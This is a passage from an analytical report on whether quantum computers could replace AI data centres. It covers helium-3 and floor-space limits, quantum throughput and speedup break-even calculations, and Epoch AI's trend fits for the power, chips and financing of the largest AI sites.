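Superconducting machines also need helium-3, a rare form of helium. Their dilution refrigerators mix it with the much more common helium-4 to reach temperatures close to absolute zero. The United States has traditionally had one of the world's largest production capacities for helium-3, but McCollum and colleagues estimate that its 2025 capacity could supply only a small number of large superconducting machines a year.

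The shortage mainly affects how many machines companies can build. According to Parker and Vermeer, refrigerators designed since about 2010 recycle their helium in a closed loop and so consume far less. An operating machine would need little new gas, but every additional refrigerator needs an initial supply, so the number of refrigerators is a rough guide to the demand. At 4,158 qubits each, the 20-million-qubit design would need about 4,810 refrigerators, a million-qubit design about 241, and the smallest cat-qubit design six. Algorithms and codes that reduce the number of qubits would cut the demand for helium-3 by about the same factor.

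Larger refrigerators might hold more qubits for the same amount of helium-3, but they might also need more of the gas each. Another option is to use warmer qubits, because those operating above 1 to 2 kelvin need little or no helium-3, according to McCollum and colleagues. The modelled spin-qubit machine works at about 1 kelvin, at the edge of that range. Companies could also look for new sources of helium-3, and the comment mentions current discussion of mining it on the Moon.

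### Floor area and planned machines

Estimates of floor area are rarer than estimates of power. The 20-qubit superconducting computer at Garching covers 5.7 square metres. If every refrigerator and its equipment took up the same area, RAND's machine would cover about 27,000 square metres, not counting aisles, pumps in other rooms or electrical equipment. At the power density of the main buildings at Stargate Abilene, 125 MW would require about 55,000 square metres, or 15% of those buildings' footprint. Using the Garching figure again, the million-qubit version would cover about 1,400 square metres and the smallest cat-qubit design 34 square metres. Refrigerators with thousands of qubits would probably be larger than the one at Garching, so the areas based on it are more likely to be too low than too high.

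The spin-qubit machine would need only one refrigerator, but its electronics would not fit into one cabinet. Its 3 million electrodes would share 6,000 signal lines, which would require 750 of the eight-channel instruments in the model. Decoding would need a few hundred server processors at the power the study assumes. The electronics around the refrigerator would probably take up more floor space than the refrigerator.

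Parker and Vermeer cite a 2022 study by Webber and colleagues that estimated the area of the ion traps needed to break an RSA-2048 key. At an error rate of 0.1%, the traps would cover 3,600 square metres, about half a football pitch. At 0.01%, they would cover 324 square metres, and better connections between distant qubits would reduce that to 6.25 square metres. These areas exclude the lasers and control equipment. The largest area is 576 times the smallest, so the space an ion-trap computer needs depends even more on hardware quality than on the choice of algorithm.

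Companies plan to build smaller machines. In early 2023, IBM planned to link up to three of its System Two refrigerators, which together would hold more than 10,000 physical qubits. At 26 kW each, three would draw about 78 kW, less than one current Nvidia rack draws. IBM had also tested a small version of a refrigerator that it hoped would eventually hold a million qubits. A working full-size version could replace most of the 241 refrigerators in the million-qubit calculation, and both the power and the floor area would probably fall well below RAND's figures.

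The Canadian start-up Nord Quantique plans to build a machine with 1,000 logical qubits by 2031, according to Live Science's *A first in applied physics*. Its qubits have error correction built in, so the company expects to avoid the large groups of physical qubits that other designs need. It projects that the machine would fit inside a data centre and use far less energy than current designs. The machine would have fewer logical qubits than any of the designs described here for breaking an RSA-2048 key.

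## Algorithm analysis: whether quantum hardware could do the work of an AI data centre

A quantum computer that fits in one room would reduce the need for AI campuses only if it could do their work. Most of that work is multiplying large matrices, which are tables of numbers. Quantum hardware is poorly suited to this because its logical operations are slow, loading ordinary data takes many of them, and each run returns very little of the result. Quantum computers are much more promising for problems with little data and a suitable mathematical structure, such as simulating molecules.

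A neural network stores what it has learned in matrices of adjustable numbers called parameters. Each training step has four parts:

1. The chips multiply a batch of training data by the network's matrices to produce predictions.
2. They compare the predictions with the correct answers.
3. Further matrix multiplications show how changing each parameter would reduce the error.
4. The chips update the parameters and move on to the next batch.

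Training repeats this over a huge dataset. EPRI's *Quantum Computing and AI Infrastructure* describes the work as trillions of matrix multiplications, additions and similar operations, which thousands of processor cores carry out at the same time.

### Operations per second

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, compared one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, with a quantum computer that might exist in the coming decades. They gave the quantum computer 10,000 logical qubits and a time of 10 microseconds per logical operation. Its speed at multiplying 16-bit decimal numbers follows in four steps:

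1. Multiplying the 10-bit digit parts of two such numbers takes 200 three-qubit operations, one after another.
2. At 10 microseconds each, that is 2 milliseconds.
3. One multiplying circuit needs about 474 logical qubits, mostly to prepare magic states, so 21 circuits fit on the machine.
4. Together, the 21 circuits complete 10,500 multiplications per second.

The table gives the results for three kinds of arithmetic and for moving data in and out. The last column is calculated by division.

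| Measure | One A100 chip | Future quantum computer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit decimal multiply-adds per second | 195 trillion | 10,500 | 19 billion |
| 32-bit integer multiply-adds per second | 9.75 trillion | 830 | 12 billion |
| Single-bit logic operations per second | 4,992 trillion | 235,000 | 21 billion |
| Data in or out, gigabits per second | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices takes a trillion multiply-adds. At these rates, the A100 would need about 5 milliseconds and the quantum computer would need three years.

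Even if the quantum computer drew only 100 kilowatts (kW), as the million-qubit spin design would, it would use more than a trillion times as much energy as Colossus 2 for the same arithmetic. Each multiply-add would take about 10 joules on the quantum computer. Colossus 2 uses 845 watts per H100-equivalent, which can perform about 500 trillion 16-bit multiply-adds per second, so each multiply-add takes less than 2 trillionths of a joule.

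These figures favour the quantum computer, because Hoefler and colleagues ignore additions and assume that any two qubits can interact directly. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimates a slower operation for superconducting qubits, with a Toffoli gate taking 5.5 rounds of error correction for each unit of code distance. At a distance of 30 and one microsecond per round, the gate takes about 170 microseconds. The paper estimates that the same gate takes about 17 milliseconds on trapped ions. An ordinary 3-gigahertz processor completes a clock cycle in a third of a nanosecond.

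More magic-state factories could make the superconducting machine 10 to 100 times faster, but would require many more physical qubits. The machine would still be far slower than one AI chip at matrix multiplication.

### Loading the data and reading the answer

The quantum computer's rate of 1 gigabit per second assumes that it needs one operation per bit and uses all 10,000 logical qubits for the transfer. A terabyte of training data would take more than two hours to load, compared with less than a second for the A100. Measurement also destroys the quantum state, so the machine may have to load the data again for every run.

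Many proposed algorithms avoid this calculation by assuming a quantum random access memory (QRAM), a device that would look up many stored values at once in superposition. But a QRAM would itself need error correction and control. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that the ordinary processors needed to run it could often solve the original problem directly.

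Readout is a separate limit, because each run returns only one bit per qubit. For a model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each, reading out every parameter once at 1 gigabit per second would take 4.4 hours, and training updates the parameters many times. Any value estimated by repeated sampling takes longer still. Niu and colleagues note that the number of runs grows with the square of the precision, so each extra decimal digit takes a hundred times as many runs.

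Loading data and reading out results can cancel even a quantum speedup that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A well-known quantum algorithm solves certain systems of linear equations exponentially faster than classical methods, but according to Hoefler and colleagues, this advantage disappears if the machine has to load the matrix from memory or return the full solution. The advantage can remain if a short formula generates the matrix and the user wants only a summary of the solution.

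### Why a quadratic speedup is usually too small

A slow machine can still finish first if its algorithm takes far fewer steps. The best-known general quantum speedup is *quadratic*, meaning that a quantum computer needs about M evaluations of a function where a classical computer needs M². Grover's algorithm gives this speedup for searching an unsorted set, and related algorithms give it for optimisation, random simulation and parts of machine learning.

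Babbush and colleagues calculate how large a problem must be before the saving pays for the slower hardware. Let t_Q be the time for one evaluation on the quantum computer, t_C the time on the classical one, and d the degree of the speedup (2 for quadratic, 3 for cubic, 4 for quartic). The running times are

quantum: M × t_Q; classical: M^d × t_C.

They are equal when M = (t_Q / t_C)^(1/(d − 1)), so the quantum computer breaks even after

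T* = t_Q × (t_Q / t_C)^(1/(d − 1)).

The classical computer is faster on any problem it finishes in less than the break-even time. If the classical work can be split among many processors, their combined speedup multiplies the ratio t_Q / t_C and raises the break-even time further.

The paper applies this to simulated annealing, a method that improves a solution through random changes, on a problem with 512 variables. One quantum step needs about 2,600 Toffoli gates and takes 440 milliseconds, while a classical step takes 7 nanoseconds. The break-even times are:

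| Speedup | One processor core | 1,000 times faster through parallel work | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Only the quadratic row describes a known algorithm for this task. The others show how quickly the problem shrinks with a larger speedup.

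Hoefler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by fixing the run time at about two weeks and asking how complicated the function can be. A quadratic speedup allows only 0.2 multiplications of 16-bit decimal numbers per evaluation, a cubic speedup allows 45,800, and a quartic speedup allows 2.8 million. Both papers come from researchers at companies that build quantum computers, who had no obvious reason to understate what the machines can do.

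The two-week calculation compares a quantum computer with a single classical chip, which draws far less power than the quantum computer would. Comparing machines of equal power makes the result worse for the quantum computer. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 100 kW can power about 118 H100-equivalents. For a function that needs just one 16-bit multiplication, the break-even time would rise from about two months against one chip to about 17 years.

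Faster error correction could change this. In the annealing example, if parallel processing makes the classical hardware 1,000 times faster, Toffoli gates 100 times faster would cut the break-even time from 880 years to 32 days. Gates 1,000 times faster would cut it to 7.7 hours, but Babbush and colleagues think that would probably take a major breakthrough. A quadratic speedup is also more likely to help with problems that classical computers can't divide among many processors. AI training isn't such a problem, since it already runs on hundreds of thousands of chips.

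### The problems that survive

Quantum computers are most promising for problems that combine an exponential speedup with little data. Hoefler and colleagues name code-breaking by Shor's algorithm and the simulation of quantum systems in chemistry, materials science and physics. In a chemistry simulation, for example, the input may be a description of one molecule and the output a single energy. Hoefler and colleagues list many current approaches to training machine-learning models among the applications unlikely to benefit, along with weather simulation, fluid dynamics and database search.

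Simulation includes more than calculating a molecule's lowest energy. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) discusses cooling a quantum system to a local minimum, a state whose energy no small change can lower. Quantum computers can find such states efficiently, but classical computers can do so only if they can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can, which most researchers doubt.

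The programs planned for useful quantum computers are short by AI standards. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) predicts broad practical advantage in tasks such as chemistry, materials science and cryptography from machines that can perform between a billion and a trillion quantum operations. One Nvidia A100 GPU performs a trillion multiply-adds in about 5 milliseconds. The two kinds of operation are not interchangeable, but the comparison shows that a useful quantum computer's advantage would have to come from needing far fewer operations.

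### Bitcoin mining as a worked case

Bitcoin mining shows what happens to a quadratic speedup once all the hardware is included. Miners search for a block of data whose *hash*, a scrambled 256-bit summary, falls below a target. With no known shortcut, they try one candidate after another. Grover's algorithm would need only about the square root of that number of attempts. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* calculates the qubits and power this would take. BTQ Technologies funded the study, and a team from the company co-wrote it.

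At the difficulty of January 2025, a classical miner needs about 5 × 10²³ attempts on average, while Grover's algorithm needs about 5 × 10¹¹ steps. Three kinds of overhead then use up the saving:

- **The hash circuit.** A quantum computer has to calculate the hash reversibly, without discarding intermediate results. One calculation takes about 300,000 T gates, operations that each consume a magic state, and every Grover step has to calculate the hash and then undo it.
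- **Magic states.** Hundreds to thousands of factories have to supply these states. In an example at the lowest difficulty, the machine needs 614 factories and 1.6 million physical qubits.
- **The deadline.** Another miner finds a block about every ten minutes, so a quantum miner can't let one long search run to the end.

In the easy example, 51,000 Grover steps take about 8,000 seconds, or 0.16 seconds per step. At that speed, one machine would need about 2,600 years for a full search at the 2025 difficulty. Adding machines helps much less than it does for classical miners. A Grover search's chance of success grows with the square of its running time, so a search that stops after ten minutes has almost no chance of success. Adding machines raises that chance only in proportion to their number, which loses most of the quadratic advantage.

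The study concludes that a fleet of superconducting quantum computers would need about 10²³ physical qubits and 10²⁵ watts, while the existing Bitcoin network draws 10 to 15 gigawatts. It gives the ratio between the two power figures as about 10¹⁴, although its rounded figures imply nearly 10¹⁵. Even at the lowest mining difficulty, about 100 trillion times easier, the fleet would draw 9,500 megawatts, more than seven times the IT power of Colossus 2.

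The assumed power per qubit, about 67 watts after losses, is roughly ten times RAND's estimate. But even at 1 milliwatt per qubit, the fleet would draw about 10²⁰ watts, billions of times more than the network. Mining is an especially hard case for quantum hardware because the work divides perfectly among classical machines and companies make chips solely for it. Mining has no large dataset to load, so the result is due entirely to slow operations and the deadline.

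### A Fourier transform that saves energy before time

The neutral-atom machine that Alves and colleagues modelled could use less energy than a supercomputer on the Fourier transform, even where the supercomputer was faster. *Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation* finds the same for spin qubits and estimates how large the problem must be for the quantum computer to save energy. The classical method, the fast Fourier transform (FFT), takes about q × 2^q operations on a list of 2^q values. The quantum Fourier transform (QFT) takes about q² gates on q qubits, whose superposition can represent the same list.

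Without error correction, the modelled machine performs a million gates per second at about 10 kW, or 0.01 joules per gate. That is about a billion times the energy per FLOP of KAIROS, the most efficient supercomputer in the study's benchmark. One gate also takes more than a trillion times as long as a FLOP on El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer. Because the gap in energy is smaller than the gap in time, the quantum computer gains an advantage in energy first. Allowing for 1,024 runs, the study finds that the QFT uses less energy than the FFT from about 45 qubits and less time from about 57. With error correction at a code distance of 9, these thresholds rise to 69 and 75 logical qubits.

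A computer that draws less power than the one it is compared with matches it on energy before matching it on speed, so the energy crossover comes first. KAIROS, the benchmark for energy, draws 46 kW. If it were also the benchmark for time, the time crossover would be at about 47 qubits, so most of the 12-qubit gap comes from comparing speed with a much larger supercomputer.

According to the study, the FFT and the QFT do not perform equivalent tasks. The FFT calculates and returns every frequency, while the QFT leaves the frequencies in a quantum state, and 1,024 measurements can only estimate some of them. The energy estimate also leaves out the energy needed to prepare the input. The input for 45 qubits is a list of 35 trillion values. At 16 bits per value and 1 gigabit per second, loading it would take about six and a half days for each run, or 18 years for 1,024 runs.

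The claim of an early energy saving assumes that the resources needed to prepare the input grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of qubits. This generally isn't true for a list of arbitrary data. The QFT is more useful inside a larger program such as Shor's algorithm, where earlier steps calculate the input and the user needs only a short answer. The result is therefore relevant to code-breaking and some simulations, but it gives little reason to expect energy savings in AI training.

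### Proven advantages in machine learning

Some advantages of quantum machine learning don't depend on a quadratic speedup, so its results are stronger than the crossover argument suggests. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) describes one such result, in which Liu and colleagues built a classification problem from the discrete logarithm, which Shor's algorithm can solve. A quantum method learns to classify the examples accurately. No efficient classical method can do much better than guessing, provided that discrete logarithms are as hard for classical computers as researchers believe. The advantage holds despite the errors from a limited number of measurements. However, Liu and colleagues designed the dataset around a problem known to suit quantum computers, and nobody has shown that natural datasets have similar structure.

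The 2026 paper by Zhao and colleagues describes a method for ordinary data that needs no QRAM. The quantum computer receives one random sample at a time, applies a small operation that depends on it, and discards it. Over many samples, these operations build an approximate way to query the whole dataset in superposition. A second technique extracts a compact classical model from the result.

The paper proves that a quantum computer can classify data this way with a memory that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. A classical computer that sees the same number of samples needs a memory almost proportional to the number of features, even with unlimited computing time. In some tasks where the data keep changing, a classical computer with too little memory would also need vastly more samples. The proof relies only on quantum mechanics, so no classical algorithm can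 remove the advantage.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on film reviews and on measurements of gene activity in single cells. In simulations on classical computers, fewer than 60 logical qubits matched classical methods that used 10,000 to a million times as many units of memory.

This seriously challenges the view that classical data rule out a quantum advantage, but it saves memory, not time. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which take up about 240 megabytes at 32 bits each, a tiny part of an AI rack's memory. The quantum computer still has to process every sample, and the number of samples grows with the square of the number of queries. If each sample took a single 10-microsecond operation, the machine could process at most 100,000 samples per second.

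The proofs cover solving linear equations, a simple form of classification and reducing data to a few main variables, under conditions such as sparse data. They do not cover training a large neural network. Babbush and McClean, who helped develop the crossover argument, also co-wrote the paper. The two results are compatible because the crossover argument concerns running time and the proofs concern memory.

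Generating data is another candidate. *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (2025) reports a quantum advantage in learning to produce samples, supported by theory and experiment. Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026), in *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, accept that researchers have demonstrated such an advantage, but warn that quantum models that are easy to train may also be easier for classical computers to simulate. Better classical algorithms have already overturned several earlier claims of a quantum speedup in machine learning.

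### Quantum processors beside GPUs

A quantum computer could help AI by supplying training data, while GPUs continued to do the matrix multiplications. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI report proofs that adding data from a quantum computer to a training set can make a classical model more powerful than classical computation alone allows. In chemistry, a quantum computer could calculate the properties of molecules that are too difficult for classical methods. A neural network on GPUs could then learn from those results and quickly predict the properties of other molecules. Only the description of each molecule and a few results would have to pass between the machines, so loading and readout would matter little.

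The number of training examples would be small at first. A calculation of a billion sequential logical operations, at 10 microseconds each, takes 2.8 hours, and one of a trillion takes 116 days. Parallel operations or more machines would shorten this, but the dataset would be valuable for the accuracy of its examples rather than their number.

Niu and colleagues describe quantum processors as accelerators inside larger computing systems, which send each part of a task to the hardware that handles it most efficiently. They cite prototypes from IBM and from Nvidia, whose system is called NVQLink. How much time this could save depends on how much of the work suits the quantum processor. If the processor instantly finished work that had taken a tenth of a program's running time, the program would run only 11% faster.

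AI can also help quantum computers. Tomašev and colleagues describe AlphaQubit, a neural network that decodes the errors in a quantum computer, and a successor that can process a round of error correction in under a microsecond. Quantum computers that use such decoders would add to the demand for AI chips.

EPRI expects infrastructure for AI-related computing to be about 90% GPU-based and 10% quantum in the long term. It assigns training, large-scale use of models and data preparation to GPUs, and molecular simulation and specialised optimisation to quantum hardware. It expects GPUs to do most AI computing until at least mid-century, though quantum computers might handle some specialised optimisation and matrix operations 20 to 30 years from 2025.

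The 90/10 split agrees in general direction with the throughput and crossover calculations, but it is a judgement. EPRI publishes no model behind it and does not say whether the percentages refer to power, spending or the number of machines. Power seems unlikely, because EPRI says in the same document that quantum facilities will add minimal load compared with GPU clusters. The 10% also includes post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption that runs on ordinary computers and is designed to resist quantum attacks.

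## Trend fits: how fast AI sites grow and what limits them

Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The power of the largest site has doubled about every ten months. Both rates are based on a short period and a few sites. The largest sites planned for 2028 would have about half the power expected from the trend.

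### How the fits work

Epoch AI's power fit uses only record-holders. Its researchers put their dated estimates of IT power in order and kept each one that exceeded all the earlier ones. Epoch AI found six such records between mid-2024 and September 2026:

| Date | Site | IT power (MW) | Fitted trend (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 237 | 207 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 | 323 |
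| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 | 429 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 | 648 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 | 795 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 | 962 |

The trend comes from a *log-linear regression*, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of the power:

ln(power) = a + b × time.

A straight line on this scale means growth by the same percentage every year. The slope b is about 0.82 per year, so power grows by a factor of e^0.82, or about 2.3, each year. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 0.85 years, or about ten months.

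The fit for computing capacity uses the same method on ten records and gives growth of 3.3 times a year. Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus each held the computing record for a time but never the power record, because their chips did more arithmetic per watt than those at New Carlisle.

Six points are very few for a trend, and they aren't independent, since New Carlisle twice broke its own record. The 90% confidence interval for growth in power runs from 1.9 to 2.7 times a year. The *prediction interval*, which gives the range where a new record would probably fall, is wider. It allows for the scatter of the points around the line and for error in the slope, which matters more the further the line extends. For a record x years from the average date of the six points, its half-width on the logarithmic scale is

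2.13 × s × √(1 + 1/6 + x²/S).

Here s is the typical scatter of the points around the line (about 0.13), S measures how widely their dates are spread (about 2.5), and 2.13 is the multiplier for a 90% interval with six points. In mid-May 2028, x is about 2.7 years and the trend predicts about 4,600 MW, with a 90% interval of roughly 2,600 to 8,100 MW.

This formula doesn't account for errors in the estimates. Epoch AI therefore ran 10,000 simulations that randomly shifted the power and date of each record and refitted the line. The 5th and 95th percentiles for growth were 1.5 and 2.9 times a year. Random errors in the dates tend to flatten a fitted line, so Epoch AI still treats 2.3 as its central estimate. A similar exercise for computing capacity gave 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, but it also reselected the record-holders in each simulation. That favours sites whose capacity the simulation happened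 to increase, so the two ranges are not directly comparable.

The estimates from the end of November 2026 provide a first test. The power trend predicted about 1,400 MW for that date, and Colossus 2 had 1,246 MW, 11% less but well inside the prediction interval. Adding the two records set since September lowers the fitted growth to about 2.1 times a year, assuming that Colossus 2's latest expansion dates from late November. Computing capacity stayed closer to its trend, with Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents compared with a prediction of about 1.5 million.

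### Computing per watt

A site's computing capacity is its power multiplied by its computing per watt, so dividing capacity growth by power growth gives the growth in computing per watt: 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.43, or 43% a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a similar growth rate for the energy efficiency of AI hardware, roughly 40% a year.

The close match is partly luck. If growth in computing were at the low end of its simulated range and growth in power at the high end, computing per watt would be falling by about 20% a year. With the opposite combination, it would more than triple each year. Both combinations are unlikely, but they show that the two fits alone establish little about efficiency. The fits also cover different sites, and the last computing record in the sample is from May 2026, while the last power record is from June.

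The estimated growth in computing power per megawatt depends on which site is the starting point. Papillion had about 340 H100-equivalents per megawatt in August 2024, and Colossus 2 had 1,180 in November 2026, a gain of about 72% a year. Starting from Colossus 1, which had about 720 in February 2025, the gain is 32% a year. The second comparison is more reliable because SpaceXAI disclosed the chips at both of its sites. Efficiency at a site improves mainly when the operator installs a new generation of chips. At New Carlisle, where Amazon kept installing the same type of chip, the ratio rose only from about 750 to 790 between June 2025 and November 2026.

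### Growth since 2019

An earlier study by Epoch AI covered leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Their computing performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, while their hardware cost and power use both doubled every year. This implies that computing per watt rose about 25% a year.

Both newer growth rates are higher, but it isn't clear that growth has sped up. The older rate for power, 2.0, lies inside the newer confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.7, and the older rate for computing lies inside the newer simulated range. The two studies also measure slightly different things, since a supercomputer may occupy only part of a data centre.

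Comparing just two machines gives a lower rate. According to Epoch AI, the Summit supercomputer had the highest power capacity of any AI supercomputer in January 2019, at 13 MW, and Colossus later reached 280 MW. If Colossus reached that capacity in February 2025, the record grew by about 65% a year. A regression depends less on which machines come first and last, because it also uses the ones in between.

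### Forecasts compared with the November 2026 record

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five sites would reach 1 gigawatt (GW) of facility power during 2026. It called one of them, Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia (now listed as Fairwater Atlanta), borderline. The table compares those forecasts with Epoch AI's later estimates. The last column is IT power multiplied by Epoch AI's usual peak PUE, except for Abilene, where it is based on the estimate of 147 MW per building.

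| Site | Forecast for 1 GW of facility power | Reached | IT power, end of November (MW) | Facility power, end of November (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | March | 1,037 | 1,244 |
| Colossus 2 | February | June | 1,246 | 1,744 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March | not yet | 636 | 763 |
| Prometheus | May | not yet | 676 | 811 |
| Stargate Abilene | July | November | 824 | 1,176 |

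New Carlisle passed 1 GW of facility power in March but didn't pass 1 GW of IT power until October, even assuming, as Epoch AI does, that its two newest buildings had opened by then. Colossus 2 is the only other site in the table above 1 GW of IT power. The two unfinished sites would still be below 1 GW of facility power even at a PUE of 1.4.

The dates are approximate. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. Permits and images also arrive at intervals, so a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW when Epoch AI first records it above 1 GW. Each milestone has an 80% chance of falling within six months of its estimated date. New Carlisle's two-month delay could easily be a dating error, but all five sites were late. If early and late were equally likely and the sites were independent, all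 five would be late one time in 32.

SpaceXAI planned to bring Colossus 2 to 1 GW within 12 months of starting construction. It took about 15.5 months, which was still very fast.

Forecasts of size had mixed results. The November 2025 forecast was that Colossus 2 would have the most computing capacity in 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.475 million it had a year later. The forecast for Prometheus was much too high. GlobeSt reported that Epoch AI expected the site to exceed 1,360 MW by late 2026, about 70% more than its estimated facility power at the end of November.

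Some forecasts from June 2026 were also too high, and others too low. Epoch AI expected a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, run by the developer QTS, to reach 990,000 H100-equivalents in mid-November. At the end of that month it was not among the five largest sites, so it had fewer than the fifth-largest site's 769,000. In the same analysis, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.1 million and no site to exceed this by much before the second half of 2027, but within five months Colossus 2 itself was a third larger than forecast.

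### Whether growth will slow by 2028

Epoch AI's September analysis identified five expansions or new sites that would set power records by May 2028. The two due first, at New Carlisle and Colossus 2, roughly follow the trend into early 2027. The other three, Hyperion (1,676 MW), a later expansion at New Carlisle (1,925 MW) and Fairwater Wisconsin (2,263 MW), fall below the 90% prediction interval.

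Epoch AI also fitted a line with one bend to the six past records and five projected ones. The best fit put the bend between the past records and the projections. Growth was 2.3 times a year before the bend and 1.5 times a year after it, which means doubling about every 20 months. The bent line scored 6.8 points better than a straight one on a standard measure that penalises extra complexity. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown, because five of the 11 points haven't happened yet.

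The projections have two opposing biases. Construction usually finishes later than planned, which would make the slowdown worse. But Epoch AI counts planned sites only once building has begun, and it has seen sites take 1 to 3.6 years to get from the start of construction to 1 GW. A company could therefore start a site in 2027 and set a record in 2028. The unexpected growth of Colossus 2 shows that existing sites can also expand beyond known plans.

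Starting from 1,246 MW at the end of 2026, the largest site would reach about 15 GW after three years at a growth rate of 2.3 times a year, or about 4 GW at 1.5 times a year.

Growth in computing capacity would slow less than growth in power. The June analysis projected that Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, about 70% of the computing trend's central value. The site's projected power is about half the value given by the power trend. The two projections come from different dates, but newer chips would explain most of the difference between these shares.

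### Grid connections and gas turbines

Developers' plans suggest that the grid is already a constraint. Uptime Intelligence (2026), the research arm of Uptime Institute, found that proposals for sites above 100 MW were still setting records in the first half of 2026, and that the largest relied entirely on their own generators. Developers would have little reason to build power stations if the grid could supply their sites on time. Epoch AI found that the owner of Colossus 2 put gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval (quoted in Jacobs, *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center boom*).

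The same examples show that a company can build without waiting for the grid. Colossus 2 grew from 239 to 1,246 MW in just over a year, largely on gas turbines. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that expanding the US power supply "will not be a problem".

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, which supports Patel's view. A campus with 1,000 MW of IT power uses about 8.4 terawatt-hours a year at 80% utilisation. At the American industrial price that RAND used for its quantum estimate, about $72 per megawatt-hour, this electricity costs $600 million. In the same interview, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, gives the cost of renting a gigawatt of AI computing as $10 billion to $13 billion a year. Paying twice the normal price for electricity would raise the cost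 of computing by only about 5%, which most companies would accept to open a site a year earlier.

Grid capacity is therefore more likely to delay or move sites than to stop them. On-site generation is also limited, because turbines need permits and manufacturers can build only so many. Regional shortages could worsen as demand grows. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a government laboratory's projection that data centres will use between 6.7% and 12% of American electricity by 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023.

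Plans for new power supplies also overstate what companies will build. GlobeSt describes "phantom data centers", projects whose developers request electricity without firm plans to build. These requests can make a grid look fuller than it will be, and they may delay real projects waiting for a connection.

### Chips and memory

Dylan Patel expects chip supply to become the main limit. He argues that by 2030 the tightest constraint will be ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, and he foresees an "enormous" shortage of memory. A company can buy turbines to get round a slow grid connection, but it can't easily replace a manufacturer that has few or no competitors.

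So far, chip supply has kept growing quickly. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. This growth is slower than in 2023 but shows no sign of stopping. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world had about 20 million AI chips in August 2026 and could have about 200 million by the end of 2028 if the number doubles every nine months.

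The largest site has been growing faster than the world total by taking a bigger share of the chips. Its computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year, compared with about 2.6 times for the world total in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so Colossus 2 holds at most about 7% of the world's capacity. A chip shortage would therefore hold back the industry as a whole before it made a larger single site impossible. It could still delay a particular site whose owner had ordered too few chips. Patel says Nvidia secured production capacity early at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, while Google is getting "squeezed".

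How well a chip runs AI models depends on its memory as well as its peak arithmetic speed. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates how many requests the world's chips could serve at once when models carry out long tasks in many steps. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the analysis, explains that the measure includes the size and speed of each chip's memory and the connections between chips. By this measure, one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of eight older H200s.

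These capacities are calculated, and in a test with one AI model the GB300 handled only about half the calculated amount of work. Epoch AI also expects the growth to slow, because the next generation of Nvidia chips should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only 2.2. Even so, a site's capacity for serving users can grow much faster than its H100-equivalents.

### Financing

The cost of keeping up with the trend is rising as fast as the sites are growing. If Colossus 2 grew from 1,246 MW by a factor of 2.3 in one year, it would add about 1.6 GW of IT power, including about 1.4 GW for servers. In November 2025, Epoch AI put the typical cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so the expansion would cost about $62 billion. That is about 10% of the roughly $600 billion that SemiAnalysis forecast Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft would together invest in 2026. Epoch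 AI's earlier study projected a supercomputer in 2030 that would need 9 GW and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

The companies' income may not cover this for much longer. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or spend their savings. Satariano and colleagues report investors' fears that companies are spending faster than they can profit from AI. They also point to the railway boom of the 1800s and the dot-com bubble, after which companies that had overspent went out of business.

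Investors were still willing to provide the money in 2026. Epoch AI's August analysis of Anthropic's plans concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. Dwarkesh Patel notes that OpenAI had raised $110 billion and Anthropic $30 billion. He suggests that the two might add about 4 GW during the year, which would cost $40 billion to $52 billion a year to rent. The money raised would cover more than two years of that rent.

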